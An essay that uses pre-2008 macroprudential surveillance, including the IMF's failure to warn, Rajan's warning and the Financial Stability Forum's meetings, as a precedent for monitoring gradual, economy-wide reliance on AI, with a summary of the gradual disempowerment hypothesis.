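# Macroprudential surveillance before 2008 as a precedent for monitoring slow, economy-wide reliance on AI

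## Systemic risk and the idea of watching for it

Macroprudential surveillance is regular official monitoring of a financial system as a whole to find dangers early and warn those who can act on them. Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, this was the job of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which reviews its member countries' economies; the Financial Stability Forum, founded in 1999 as a committee of finance ministries, central banks and regulators; and the central banks, along with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which serves them as a bank and research centre. Officials at all of these institutions noticed weaknesses that later turned out to matter, but this did not lead to a clear warning. After the crisis, governments rebuilt the arrangements with new indicators and stress tests, and gave some authorities new legal powers.

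This record has recently drawn interest from outside finance. Some AI researchers suspect that societies may slowly come to depend on AI systems across the whole economy, without anyone deciding that they should. Nobody has much practice in monitoring such a change, but financial authorities have long experience with something similar, though much of that experience has been bad.

### Ten sound banks

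Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working, rather than just one firm in it. *Elements of Effective Macroprudential Policies* (2016), by the IMF, the BIS and the Financial Stability Board (FSB, the Forum's successor), defines it for finance as the risk that damage to all or part of the financial system disrupts financial services so widely that it seriously harms the rest of the economy.

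In a simple example, ten identical banks each hold 70 in ordinary loans and 30 in the same mortgage bond, and each owes 94 to depositors and other lenders. The remaining 6 is the bank's capital, the owners' own money, which absorbs losses first. Capital must be at least 5 percent of assets, so every bank passes. Then the bond loses 5 percent of its price, and each bank's capital falls below the limit. The usual remedy is to sell some bonds and use the proceeds to pay off debt. This works for a single bank because one seller barely moves the price. But all ten banks sell in the same week, which pushes the price down by another 10 percent.

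| One of the ten banks | Loans | Bonds | Debt | Capital | Capital as share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 30 | 94 | 6 | 6.0% |
| Bond price falls 5% | 70 | 28.5 | 94 | 4.5 | 4.6% |
| Bank sells 8.5 of bonds, repays debt | 70 | 20 | 85.5 | 4.5 | 5.0% |
| All ten have sold, price falls another 10% | 70 | 18 | 85.5 | 2.5 | 2.8% |

To get back to 5 percent, each bank would now have to sell 38 of assets, but it has only 18 of bonds left. This calculation slightly understates the banks' losses, because it assumes they made the first sale at the old price. No manager broke a rule or did anything foolish. An inspector who had visited any one of the banks a month earlier would have correctly judged it sound on its own.

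Andrew Crockett, then head of the BIS and chairman of the Financial Stability Forum, called such cases fallacies of composition in a speech to a conference of bank supervisors, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (2000). Besides sales into a falling market, he mentioned lending in a recession. One bank is wise to tighten its lending standards, but if every bank does so, the economy weakens further and the quality of their existing loans declines.

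In the speech, Crockett also carefully defined the field's two main terms. Microprudential oversight tries to limit the chance that any individual institution fails, mainly to protect its depositors. Macroprudential oversight tries to limit the cost to the economy when large parts of the system get into trouble together. Crockett compared the system to an investor's portfolio. The microprudential supervisor gives each security equal and separate attention, while the macroprudential supervisor cares how the whole portfolio performs, and therefore about which holdings are biggest and which are likely to fall at the same time. He thought the maxim "every bank is sound, so the system is stable" set too strict a standard, because an occasional bank failure does no great harm and guarding against every failure weakens market discipline. He also thought it offered too little protection, because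 it ignored how banks affect one another when they all protect themselves at once.

So the idea was around well before the crisis. About ten months before the markets seized up, Crockett's successor, Knight, judged in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability* (2006) that the macroprudential view had gained ground among regulators but still faced analytical, institutional and political hurdles.

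### The crisis of 2007–09

In the years up to 2006, American lenders made housing loans on ever easier terms. Many were subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records. The lenders often did not keep the loans. Through securitisation, financial firms pooled large numbers of mortgages and sold investors claims on the repayments, and rating agencies gave many of these claims their top grade. Banks and investment firms also held the claims, and bought them mostly with borrowed money. This high leverage meant that a small fall in value could wipe out a firm's own stake. Much of the borrowing was short-term funding that a firm had to renew every few days or weeks, often with the same claims as collateral.

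House prices peaked in 2006. By mid-2007 defaults on subprime loans had brought down some hedge funds and mortgage companies, and nobody could tell where the remaining losses lay. Short-term lenders asked for more collateral or stopped lending. Firms that lost funding had to sell securities, which pushed down prices and weakened everyone holding similar ones, much like the ten banks. Between March and September 2008 the US government supported rescues of the investment bank Bear Stearns and the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Then, in September, the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Investors fled from money market funds, which many had considered as safe as cash, capital stopped flowing across borders, and economic activity dropped sharply across major economies.

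The crisis had an oddly small beginning. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, gave the figures in *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (2012). By the data of the time, all the subprime mortgages outstanding in 2007 came to well under $1 trillion. The fall of internet shares a few years earlier had destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth, yet only a short, mild recession followed. Bernanke's explanation was that the losses on shares were spread across many kinds of investors, whereas the mortgage losses fell on a fairly small number of highly leveraged firms at the centre of the system.

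Financial crises can be described in terms of triggers and vulnerabilities. A trigger is the event that sets off a crisis, in this case the subprime losses. Vulnerabilities are existing weaknesses that turn the event into a crisis, such as leverage, dependence on short-term funding, and opaque securities. This distinction suggests watching for vulnerabilities and not relying much on predicting triggers. Bernanke (2013) argued in *Monitoring the Financial System* that shocks of one kind or another are inevitable, so a watcher does best to find the weaknesses that would amplify them. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) still separates vulnerabilities from shocks, which the Board regards as inherently hard to predict.

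In 2000, Crockett called the trigger of a crisis "essentially unpredictable" and wanted authorities to measure what builds up during the boom. Bernanke drew nearly the same distinction in 2013, in reply to criticism that the Federal Reserve had failed to predict the financial crisis. The distinction may have been convenient for him, but Crockett had made it years before there was such a failure to excuse.

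During a visit to the London School of Economics, Queen Elizabeth II asked why nobody had noticed the credit crunch coming. The economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy replied in a letter, *The Global Financial Crisis* (2009), that many people had foreseen trouble but nobody had foreseen its form, timing or ferocity, and that timing matters too. Timing does matter to anyone who has to decide when to act, but expecting those who monitor risk to predict all three seems too strict a test. The IMF's own evaluators, Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues (2011), did not use it. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, they asked whether the Fund had identified the growing risks and what it had told its members about them.

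### What a watcher has to do

Any such system has to do five things: choose what to watch, collect data on it, interpret the data, give a warning, and get someone to act. The FSB (2021) set out its present surveillance framework along similar lines. Its members scan the system methodically with a shared list of types of vulnerability, compare their assessments, and publish the results in annual reports so that somebody can address the risks. Good work on four of the five tasks is worth little if the remaining one fails.

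Regulators have to decide what to watch before they turn to statistics. By 2013 the Federal Reserve was following four areas especially closely: the largest financial firms, asset markets, the debts of households and businesses, and shadow banking, meaning the firms and markets that do much of what banks do without being regulated as banks. Before the crisis, American supervisors concentrated on individual institutions and markets, and much of shadow banking fell outside their oversight.

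Bernanke pointed out that lightly regulated firms did not have to report figures that would have revealed their risks. Officials looking for those risks would therefore have found little data. Even accurate figures could omit important information. American statistics on household borrowing correctly recorded the extraordinary growth of mortgages during the boom, but because they were totals, they did not show the decline in lending standards.

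Crockett observed that measures of risk tend to be lowest near the peak of a boom, when the danger is greatest, so an analyst who takes them at face value will be most reassured at the worst time. At that point, asset prices are high, lenders ask little extra interest from risky borrowers, and banks set aside little for bad loans because few loans are going bad. More analysts do not solve this problem. According to Besley and Hennessy, one large British bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but risk calculations like theirs mostly covered one slice of business each.

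Before 2008, the BIS repeatedly warned that markets were underpricing risk, as did the Bank of England in its twice-yearly stability reports. The IMF, according to its evaluators, gave few clear warnings and remained optimistic in tone. Warnings only help if someone is able and willing to act on them. In the United States and most other rich countries, no public body had a mandate, or enough authority, to limit risks arising from the collective behaviour of financial firms. Even a body with the authority tends to hesitate. The IMF, FSB and BIS describe a bias towards inaction that arises because the costs of intervening are often immediate and the benefits uncertain. For example, a regulator who restricts mortgage lending annoys home buyers straight away but cannot show that doing so prevented a crisis.

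For each institution that watched for systemic risk before 2008, we should therefore ask at which step the process failed. An institution that never saw the danger needs a different remedy from one that saw it but could not get anyone to act.

### Reliance on AI

Reliance on AI here means how hard it would be to carry on an activity without AI systems at short notice. A company that uses AI to draft its letters, but could go back to typing them tomorrow, relies on it very little, however often it uses it. A company relies on AI heavily if an AI system runs its stock control and the only people who understood that work have been let go.

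The risk from reliance on AI is different from the financial risk of the AI boom. The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) mentions both, listing AI firms' high share prices, growing debts and circular financing, as well as the heavy reliance of companies and public authorities on a small cluster of outside providers. A collapse in AI shares would be a familiar type of financial event, and reliance could keep growing throughout it.

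The most far-reaching account of where such reliance might lead is the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues put forward in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). Under this hypothesis, people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, with no sudden takeover and no plot by machines or anyone else.

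Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve people tolerably well at present partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, but more importantly because the systems need people. Pay for human labour has made up about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70 percent of spending. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. If AI systems come to do the work more cheaply, this need shrinks, and so does the pressure to serve people. One system also can't be counted on to rescue another. If the state taxes AI profits and hands the money out, for example, citizens keep an income but depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. In the endpoint Kulveit and colleagues describe, people cannot command resources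 or affect outcomes at all, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

This hypothesis rests on reasoning about incentives, and much of it is conditional. It holds only if AI becomes a better substitute for people in nearly every role, whereas earlier technologies took over particular tasks and left people to move on to others. It also assumes that people who lose their economic usefulness will lose political power, for which the best evidence offered is the example of oil states that do not need their citizens' taxes. Heavy reliance does not have to lead to that loss of power. People are extremely reliant on electricity and have not lost control of their governments as a result. Reliance on AI is worth monitoring even if the hypothesis is wrong, because an activity that cannot continue without a supplier is exposed to whatever happens to that supplier.

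Growing reliance on AI resembles finance before 2008 in that both dangers build up over years, in steps too small to alarm anybody. Both also bring benefits as they grow. During the credit boom households had cheap loans, bankers had bonuses and the government had tax revenue to spend on schools and hospitals, and Besley and Hennessy thought this made denial almost inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect that the economy could look excellent by the usual measures, with fast growth and new technology, while human influence over it declines. Neither danger has a culprit. According to the letter to the Queen, nearly everyone was doing their own job properly, and the result was a set of imbalances over which "no single authority had jurisdiction". A firm that hands decisions to AI because its competitors have done so is, like each of the ten banks, doing what is sensible for itself.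 Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and reply that they might not. This is one reason they ask for measurements, including early-warning indicators.

The main doubt about the comparison is that reliance on AI may never end in a visible crash, as a financial build-up does. A crash settles whether there was a danger and lets researchers check which statistics had moved beforehand. In 2008 it also gave governments the political occasion for the largest changes in financial regulation since the 1930s. Kulveit and colleagues quote an "accumulative" hypothesis by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which weaknesses caused by AI build up until a triggering event brings on an irreversible collapse. The vocabulary of vulnerability and trigger fits that hypothesis with little adjustment. But the version Kulveit and colleagues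 propose needs no such event. People could stay comfortable, even grow richer, while they decide less and less, and an authority that had learned from finance to expect a crash could still be waiting for one after the harm was done.

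## Why the IMF gave no clear warning in 2004–07

The IMF had a wider view than any other institution that watched for systemic risk before 2008. It reviewed the economies of nearly every country, and its staff routinely questioned finance ministries and central banks. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, it set up an Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) to examine the Fund's work independently of its managers. Lamdany and colleagues wrote their 2011 evaluation for this office.

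The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined the Fund's surveillance from 2004 to mid-2007. Its evaluators read confidential and published papers, and interviewed Fund staff, Executive Board members, officials in member countries and people at private financial firms. They compared these accounts and dropped unusual views unless they found further support for them. They judged the Fund on whether it had spotted the vulnerabilities and warned its members, not on whether it had predicted the crisis.

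The evaluators openly used hindsight, because they wanted to draw lessons more than to assign blame. Hindsight can make the IMF's record look better than it was, because a passing remark from 2005 can look like a warning once the crisis has happened. It can also make the record look worse, by making it seem obvious which of dozens of remarks deserved attention.

### How the surveillance worked

The Fund published two global reports twice a year. The *World Economic Outlook* (WEO) mainly covered growth, inflation and trade, and the *Global Financial Stability Report* (GFSR) covered financial markets and institutions. Other departments and the Executive Board, whose 24 directors represent the member governments, commented on the drafts. The Board also held confidential sessions on the main risks to the world economy.

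The Fund examined each country separately through Article IV consultations, the regular reviews that its founding treaty requires. Economists from the "area department" responsible for the country's region visit, talk to officials and write a staff report, which the Board discusses. In 1999 the Fund and the World Bank added the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), in which specialists study a country's banks, markets and regulators in depth. Participation was voluntary before the crisis. In 2001 the Fund also launched the Vulnerability Exercise, which covered only emerging markets. Several departments together rated these countries for weaknesses in their finances, government budgets and foreign payments.

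The parts of IMF surveillance rarely used one another's findings, though in principle they could. If the economists working on the GFSR noticed that banks were selling off their mortgage risk, those visiting Washington could ask American regulators who was buying it, and an FSAP team could check whether the buyers could bear the losses.

### Risks in the text and calm in the headline

The headline messages were cheerful throughout. In April 2004 the WEO called the outlook "among the rosiest" in a decade, and in April 2006 it wrote of "an extraordinary purple patch". The GFSR had a similar tone, but it also described many of the dangers that later mattered. At various times it said that easy money was pushing asset prices above their justified level, that investors had grown complacent, and that credit risk was moving from banks to firms outside banking. The IEO found that staff described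 these risks in general terms, without estimating their size or the harm they could do, and that the reassuring overall message undermined the warnings.

In April 2006, about three months before American house prices peaked, IMF staff noted that more American home buyers were taking out unusual mortgages. Some of these loans let the borrower pay only interest at first, and on others the debt grew over time. The staff reasoned that a slower housing market would probably do little damage to the financial system, because mortgage defaults had historically been low and securitisation had spread the risk.

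This argument was flawed because the history of low defaults came mostly from older kinds of loan. IMF specialists made this point in the same year, while preparing a paper for talks on trade imbalances between the United States, China, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the euro area. As quoted by the IEO, they wrote that the new mortgages had a limited default history, that a large fall in house prices could raise defaults significantly, that banks in several countries were heavily exposed, and that nobody really knew where the transferred risk had ended up. The Fund did not follow up on the paper.

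The IMF's two world reports differed most in April 2007, the month that New Century, an American subprime lender, filed for bankruptcy. The Global Financial Stability Report said that financial risks had shifted and that investors' positions in some markets could unwind in a disorderly way, though it still called the foundations of stability strong. The World Economic Outlook forecast continued strong growth and said that risks to the world economy had declined since the previous September.

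The country reviews had the same habit of noting a weakness and then reassuring the reader, as these cases from the IEO show.

| Country | What IMF staff noted | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2006 | Banks relied more on borrowing from markets, and subprime lending was growing | Mortgage lending was not a significant direct source of vulnerability |
| Ireland, 2006 | The financial system was exposed to an overheated property market | The outlook for the financial system was positive |
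| Switzerland, 2007 | The two largest banks had high leverage and large foreign exposures | The Article IV report played down the system-wide risks in the FSAP update |
| Iceland, 2007 | Bank assets had grown to almost ten times GDP | Banks were well placed to withstand large shocks |
| United States, 2007 | Subprime defaults were rising and many specialist lenders had failed | Systemic risks appeared low and a soft landing was most likely |

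The Swiss case is probably the most telling, because the financial specialists did good work. They drew attention to the leverage of the two largest banks, recognised that an American housing slump could hurt Switzerland, and recommended stronger supervision of both banks, particularly of their ability to meet sudden demands for cash. IMF staff left that recommendation out of the same year's Article IV report, as Nancy Wagner, one of the evaluation's two leaders, noted in a background paper.

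The Fund did warn loudly about global imbalances. The United States was importing far more than it exported and borrowing the difference from abroad, while Asian countries and oil exporters ran matching surpluses. The Fund feared that foreign investors would abruptly sell their dollar assets, causing the dollar to plunge and interest rates to jump. During the crisis, investors sought safety in dollar assets instead. The IEO thought the imbalances deserved attention but criticised the Fund for not connecting them with the financial system, where foreign money had helped push up asset prices and encouraged investors to take more risk.

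In a confidential session in July 2007, IMF staff told the Board that the global expansion would remain strong, and they raised their growth forecast. This counts against the explanation that the Fund spoke frankly in private but softened its public warnings to avoid starting a panic. So does a background paper on the world reports by Angana Banerji, a member of the evaluation team, which charts the concerns that staff highlighted in such sessions between 2004 and 2008. Oil prices appear fifteen times and household debt twelve times, but liquidity only twice and credit derivatives once.

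Many officials interviewed for the evaluation admitted that they had time to read only the executive summaries of the world reports, so they were likely to miss a danger described deep in a report with a cheerful summary. Some also complained that Fund staff gave them long lists of risks with no priorities, which left them unsure how to respond.

### Rajan's warning

Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, gave the clearest warning from inside the Fund in August 2005, at a Federal Reserve conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He accepted that financial innovation allowed the system to spread risk more widely, but argued that under certain conditions it could also leave countries more exposed to financial turmoil than before.

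Rajan argued that investment managers had growing incentives to take risks, which could drive asset prices away from what the assets were worth, and that low interest rates made this worse. Meanwhile, firms other than banks were managing more of people's savings, and the use of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, was growing exponentially. If confidence failed in these conditions, banks might stop lending to one another, and a full liquidity crisis could follow. Rajan asked supervisors to be more vigilant and central banks to watch for shortages of liquidity. He said the downturn he described was improbable but would be very costly.

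Rajan's speech described something close to what began two years later. The IMF put the speech on its website, and Rajan repeated the argument in the Fund's magazine and elsewhere. But the Independent Evaluation Office found that it had no influence on the Fund's work programme, the World Economic Outlook or the Global Financial Stability Report. The optimistic passage about American mortgages appeared eight months after the speech.

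This is odd, because Rajan also headed the research department, which prepares the WEO's forecast. The forecasting process may partly explain it. The forecast draws on the views of the teams working on individual countries, so it reflects a consensus across the Fund, and an improbable event can easily drop out of a consensus forecast.

The explanation staff most often gave the evaluators was that colleagues had considered Rajan's scenario unlikely, since they saw financial markets as inherently stable. This misses his point that an unlikely event deserves preparation if it would do enough damage. Other staff thought that colleagues resented his taking the lead on financial matters. The IEO concluded that nobody clearly had the job of following up. That explanation also fits the neglect of the 2006 paper on mortgages, which had nothing to do with Rajan's standing among his colleagues.

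### Shared beliefs and missing banks

The IEO attributed the failure to analytical weaknesses, organisational impediments, problems of internal governance and political constraints. It admitted that these causes overlapped and that their relative weight was a matter of judgement. In her background paper on the country reviews, Wagner thought analytical weaknesses had mattered most, while Banerji, in a background paper on the world reports, put more weight on the Fund's culture and incentives.

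The analytical weaknesses started with shared beliefs. Most of the staff were macroeconomists, and they formed a close-knit group. They believed that market discipline and self-regulation would keep financial institutions out of serious trouble, and that crises were unlikely in rich countries with sophisticated markets. The IEO called this groupthink, the tendency of such a group to leave its basic assumptions unchallenged. Japan's banking crisis in the 1990s could have shaken the belief about rich countries, but the evaluation's advisory group said the Fund did not examine that crisis fully enough.

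Staff also deferred to the authorities they were reviewing. The American and British central banks had more data about their own banks than the IMF did, and they employed many highly qualified economists. IMF staff felt uncomfortable contradicting them, which the IEO described as perhaps a case of intellectual capture. Staff also recommended the American and British approach to other countries. In 2006 they told Germany that its banks' profits lagged behind international levels and that it needed more innovation, and in 2007 they remarked that Canada's conservative banks earned less than American ones. In February 2007 an internal task force cited the latest staff report on the United States as an example of best practice in monitoring the financial sector.

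The Fund's preferred economic models made it hard to question these views. The standard one, the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, simulated how households and firms respond to shocks such as a change in interest rates, but included only a rudimentary version of money and asset markets. Economists could use it to estimate how falling house prices would affect consumer spending, but not what would happen to a bank that had financed mortgage securities with short-term loans. In the WEO and the British reviews, IMF staff likewise worried repeatedly about expensive housing, but almost entirely because a fall in prices might reduce spending and growth.

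Olivier Blanchard, who became the IMF's chief economist after this period, admitted in 2009 that until recently he had thought financial intermediation was fairly unimportant for economic fluctuations. Some IMF teams did look directly at what households, firms and banks owned and owed, but this could mislead them because assets looked more valuable during a bubble than they were.

The IEO also suspected that confirmation bias led staff to notice evidence that suited their existing views and overlook the rest. Staff kept urging the United States to reduce its budget deficit as a way to shrink its external deficit. In 2006 analysts in another part of the Fund found that the external deficit had closely followed the saving and investment of American households and had little to do with the government's budget. Staff still gave household borrowing little attention in their reviews of the United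 States.

### Silos, careers and self-censorship

Fund staff also tended to share little knowledge outside their own units. In a survey, almost half of the respondents in area departments said they seldom or never used the GFSR, mostly because it gave them no insights about the country they worked on. The IEO had described these silos in 2006, when only 14 percent of the senior staff it surveyed said that anyone discussed WEO topics with national authorities. By the time departments formally commented on one another's drafts, the views in them were usually hard to change.

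The same department covered Britain, Ireland and Spain, which all had property booms and fast-growing debts. Its staff supported Ireland's plans to tighten rules on large mortgages, but apparently did not raise such measures with Britain. They praised Spain for making its banks set aside more money during good times against future losses, but did not suggest this to Britain or Ireland. The department could have compared the three countries without a new theory of finance.

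Some people within the Fund disagreed with the headline messages. In spring 2005 one member of the Board called the staff's favourable assessment "the calm before the storm". Most of the staff who reviewed the 2006 GFSR did not accept its conclusion that financial innovation was making the system more resilient, and neither did the Fund's top management. The Fund still published the conclusion.

Staff at the Fund had a career incentive to agree with the prevailing view. Several senior staff members told the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office that expressing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career". Those who agreed with the prevailing view suffered no penalty if it turned out to be wrong. An economist who suspected a housing bubble in 2005 and said so would have risked a quarrel with superiors and perhaps looked foolish for a year or two.

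Frequent staff changes added to the problem. Newcomers to a country team had to learn the country's circumstances before they could challenge anything, and those working on complex financial centres felt uneasy about raising difficult subjects on a first visit. Iceland had no IMF mission chief for about six months after its 2007 review. The Fund had three managing directors and an acting one during the run-up to the crisis.

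Political pressure is harder to assess. Staff and managers reported no overt pressure from the United States to change the message of the Fund's US reviews. Officials in some other large rich countries pressed staff to tone down criticism, and one economist described the concluding meetings as negotiations over language. Governments occasionally asked the Fund to replace a mission chief, and staff across the institution knew about these cases.

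The IEO concluded that political constraints had not been a major factor, with the possible exception of self-censorship. Self-censorship may have mattered more than this conclusion suggests. Many staff believed there were limits to how far they could criticise the largest shareholders. One told the evaluators, "you're owned by these governments". If economists soften a draft because they expect trouble, a government has no need to complain, and an evaluator who looks for complaints will find few. The evaluation's advisory group accepted that there was no sign of direct American pressure on the reviews of the United States, but noted that major countries had pressed the Fund over its world reports and its reviews of other countries.

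Governments also influenced what the Fund worked on. In June 2007 the Board adopted new rules for country reviews that directed attention to exchange rates, and disputes about applying them delayed several consultations when they were most needed. In 2008, as the crisis spread, the Fund's managers were occupied with a plan to cut its staff.

### Blunter advice for smaller countries

The United States had the world's largest financial system, but before the crisis it never went through the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), the IMF's most thorough examination. The IMF asked repeatedly between 2004 and 2007, but the American authorities did not agree, and the Fund could not insist because the programme was voluntary. The Fund's Board did not make the programme's stability assessment mandatory for the 25 most important financial sectors until 2010.

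An American FSAP may not have found much. The IEO regretted that there was none, and thought one might have followed up on the risks in the GFSR. But FSAP teams had gone to other rich countries and come back reassured. In the British follow-up of February 2006, for example, the team correctly noted the banks' growing reliance on market borrowing but still called the banking system one of the strongest among advanced economies. In September 2007 Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank that depended on such borrowing, needed emergency support from the Bank of England.

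The IMF generally spoke more plainly to smaller and poorer countries. Its staff consistently warned several emerging markets about credit booms, overheating and unsustainable debt. They gave Latvia clear messages about its overheated economy and fragile banks, and in early 2007 several IMF departments formed a joint group to follow the country closely and draw up contingency plans. But in 2007 the IMF's main message on Hungary, which later needed an IMF loan, was that short-term risks had receded.

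The Vulnerability Exercise also worked fairly well where the Fund used it. Using September 2007 data, it gave a medium or high vulnerability rating to every emerging market that later asked for an IMF programme. This alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because an exercise that rated nearly every country vulnerable would have done as well. But the Vulnerability Exercise focused the departments' attention on the countries most at risk, and the Fund's messages there became stronger.

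In 2003 and 2004 some senior staff and Board members suggested adding advanced economies to the exercise. The Fund did not add them until 2009, when a back-test on 2006 data pointed to high risk in some of them. The IEO could not establish exactly why the Fund had excluded them, but some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell these governments that their countries were on the list. This seems a weak reason to leave out the countries whose troubles could do the most damage elsewhere.

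A later IEO evaluation of the Fund's role in Europe's debt crisis came to similar conclusions about surveillance there. According to The Japan Times' *Airing IMF's dirty laundry* (2016), staff sometimes pointed to booming credit and large external deficits but played down what they implied, partly because they tended to think Europe was different.

### Were the data missing?

The IEO recognised that the Fund lacked some important data but did not consider this a core reason for its failure. Staff had ignored or misread much of the data they had, including figures on credit growth, leverage and household debt. They had warned of risks in emerging markets even though data there were scarce. Teams reviewing rich countries typically received the information they requested, and the IEO doubted that they would have known how to use more, given how they thought about finance.

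The evaluators also pointed out that IMF staff put the losses of financial institutions at $170–200 billion in autumn 2007, then raised the figure to about $1 trillion by April 2008 without gaining access to any additional data. This argument is less convincing than the others because public information had become much more revealing between the two estimates, as markets fell and banks announced large losses.

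IMF staff objected to the finding in their formal response. They said that at the time they could not see what banks had moved off their balance sheets, the risks in shadow banking, the links between institutions, or figures for individual banks. They argued that such data could have shown whether securitisation was spreading risk or concentrating it. They also complained that supervisors had resisted sharing data on globally important institutions. According to the summary of the Board's discussion, many directors agreed that missing data had been a concern. In a later evaluation of the Fund's statistics, the IEO itself judged that data problems were more likely to hamper crisis prevention than crisis response, and found that some countries were reluctant to share certain data.

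IMF staff were right that they could not have named the banks in danger or measured their losses in advance, but they could have given a more general warning without confidential data. House prices, household debts and the growth of risky mortgages were visible. The FBI had warned of an "epidemic" of mortgage fraud in 2004, and by mid-2006 American newspapers and magazines were full of talk about a housing bubble. Staff could have reported that debts were high, that lending was getting riskier, and that nobody could tell who would bear the losses.

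In July 2007, IMF staff attributed the limited spread of subprime trouble to the "wide dispersion of risk". Missing data cannot explain such reassurances, because staff who did not know where the risk was had no basis for saying it was widely dispersed. A lack of information should have made them more cautious, but it seems to have made them less so because they trusted the people who held the information.

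### How the Fund replied

The managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, called the failure humbling and broadly accepted the IEO's recommendations, which included hiring more financial experts, bringing outside critics into internal discussions, and protecting staff who challenged governments. The staff agreed that the Fund had failed to call attention to the growing risks but disputed parts of the IEO's explanation.

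In particular, they objected that groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation". They said they had arguably considered contrary opinions but wrongly judged the larger body of mainstream evidence to be stronger. They added that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had missed the crisis too, and that the people the evaluation praised for their foresight were mostly macroeconomists with American or British doctorates. Hiring a more varied staff might be sensible for other reasons, but the record before the crisis did not show that it would have helped.

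The staff were partly right to dispute the groupthink explanation, because Rajan, several Board members and many internal reviewers did question the basic assumptions. The way the Fund handled disagreement more easily explains why their objections had little effect. Reviewers came in late, no one had to answer them, and the headline message stayed the same. Among the staff working on the United States, though, the shared beliefs do seem to have gone largely unchallenged.

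The advisory group was harsher than the IEO. Most of its ten members had been senior central bankers, and one, William White, had warned of the dangers while at the BIS. The IEO had written of "perhaps" a case of intellectual capture, but the group saw "complete intellectual capture" of the Fund by the authorities of the United States and other advanced countries. It also said that financial experts had second-class status beside the Fund's macroeconomists.

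The IEO and the advisory group both wanted the Fund to lean more often toward stressing risks when a danger could affect the whole system. The staff feared that this would produce too many false alarms, and that economists might protect themselves by listing every conceivable risk, which would lead governments to stop listening. That fear was reasonable, because officials had already complained about long lists with no priorities. The IEO's more useful proposal was that the Fund should commit to a main forecast and clearly state the risks to it.

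Little of this advice was new. A July 2004 Fund review had already found that the country reviews did not integrate analysis of the financial sector, and studies since the Asian crisis had called for closer attention to the links between finance and the wider economy. The advisory group expressed frustration that many of its recommendations, and the IEO's, repeated earlier ones that the Fund had not done enough to carry out.

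## How the Financial Stability Forum discussed the dangers and did not act

The IMF had a large staff but no authority over the regulators of its richest members. Those regulators belonged to the Financial Stability Forum, which had almost no staff. An official who noticed a danger at a Forum meeting was in the same room as the people who could act on it, so the Forum should have found it easier than the IMF to respond.

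*How Global Watchdogs Missed a World of Trouble* (Blustein, 2012) gave the first detailed account of the Forum's meetings. Blustein, a former *Washington Post* reporter, wrote it for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, using confidential minutes and interviews with scores of officials. People interviewed after a crisis may remember being more doubtful than they were. Minutes written at the time avoid that problem, but they tend to leave out quarrels.

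### A committee with hardly any staff

In October 1998 the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors asked Hans Tietmeyer, president of the German central bank, how the many bodies overseeing international finance could work together better. Tietmeyer (1999), in *International Cooperation and Coordination in the Area of Financial Market Supervision*, replied that each body gathered information on part of the system but none could fully assess the risks. He proposed a forum whose members would pool what they knew, assess vulnerabilities and oversee the action needed. He thought this required no sweeping institutional changes.

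Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, had wanted a global regulator with strong powers but found little support, least of all in the United States. The IMF could also have taken on the work, and its second-in-command, Stanley Fischer, was furious with Crockett for agreeing to chair a separate body. But the G7 governments thought the Fund understood government budgets better than banks, and they could not fully control its staff or its Board.

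Each G7 country got three seats on the Forum, for its finance ministry, its central bank and its main financial supervisor. The IMF, the World Bank, the BIS and the international committees that write standards for banks, insurers and securities markets also had seats. Canada wanted to include the larger emerging economies, but the United States and others preferred a small group of rich members. Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Singapore joined with one seat each, and Switzerland followed in 2007. *Governing Financial Stability* (Pagliari, 2013) calls the Forum a "club of clubs", a term from the political scientist Daniel Drezner.

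The Forum normally met twice a year, decided by consensus and never voted on a matter of substance. Its secretariat had at most 7.5 full-time posts, and nearly all its staff were on loan from other institutions. The BIS paid the salaries, and Crockett told Blustein that it would have paid for many more staff, but the G7 did not want an independent bureaucracy like the IMF's.

Before each Forum meeting, a working group of senior staff from central banks, regulators and international institutions listed possible threats. The secretariat then sent members a note on these threats, and the members discussed it. The procedure did not regularly end with a named authority taking on a task and a deadline.

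### What members noticed

Several members raised relevant dangers years before the 2008 crisis. In March 2002 Jürgen Stark of the German central bank asked whether the United States had a housing bubble. About a year later Alastair Clark of the Bank of England asked who held the credit risk now that banks were selling on their mortgages, and worried that the buyers knew less about the loans than the sellers. Howard Davies, who ran Britain's financial regulator, complained in March 2003 that nobody had the data to show how much of this risk insurers were taking on. Members pressed the International Association of Insurance Supervisors for figures, but later recalled that its response was slow and inadequate.

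In its note for the September 2005 meeting, the secretariat warned that large banks with similar risk models could all rush to sell at once, like the ten banks that sell the same bond.

Blustein had the benefit of hindsight when he picked these remarks out of thousands of pages. Members also discussed Argentina's debt default, the war in Iraq, stalled trade talks and bad loans in China at these meetings. They could not easily have told which worries would matter.

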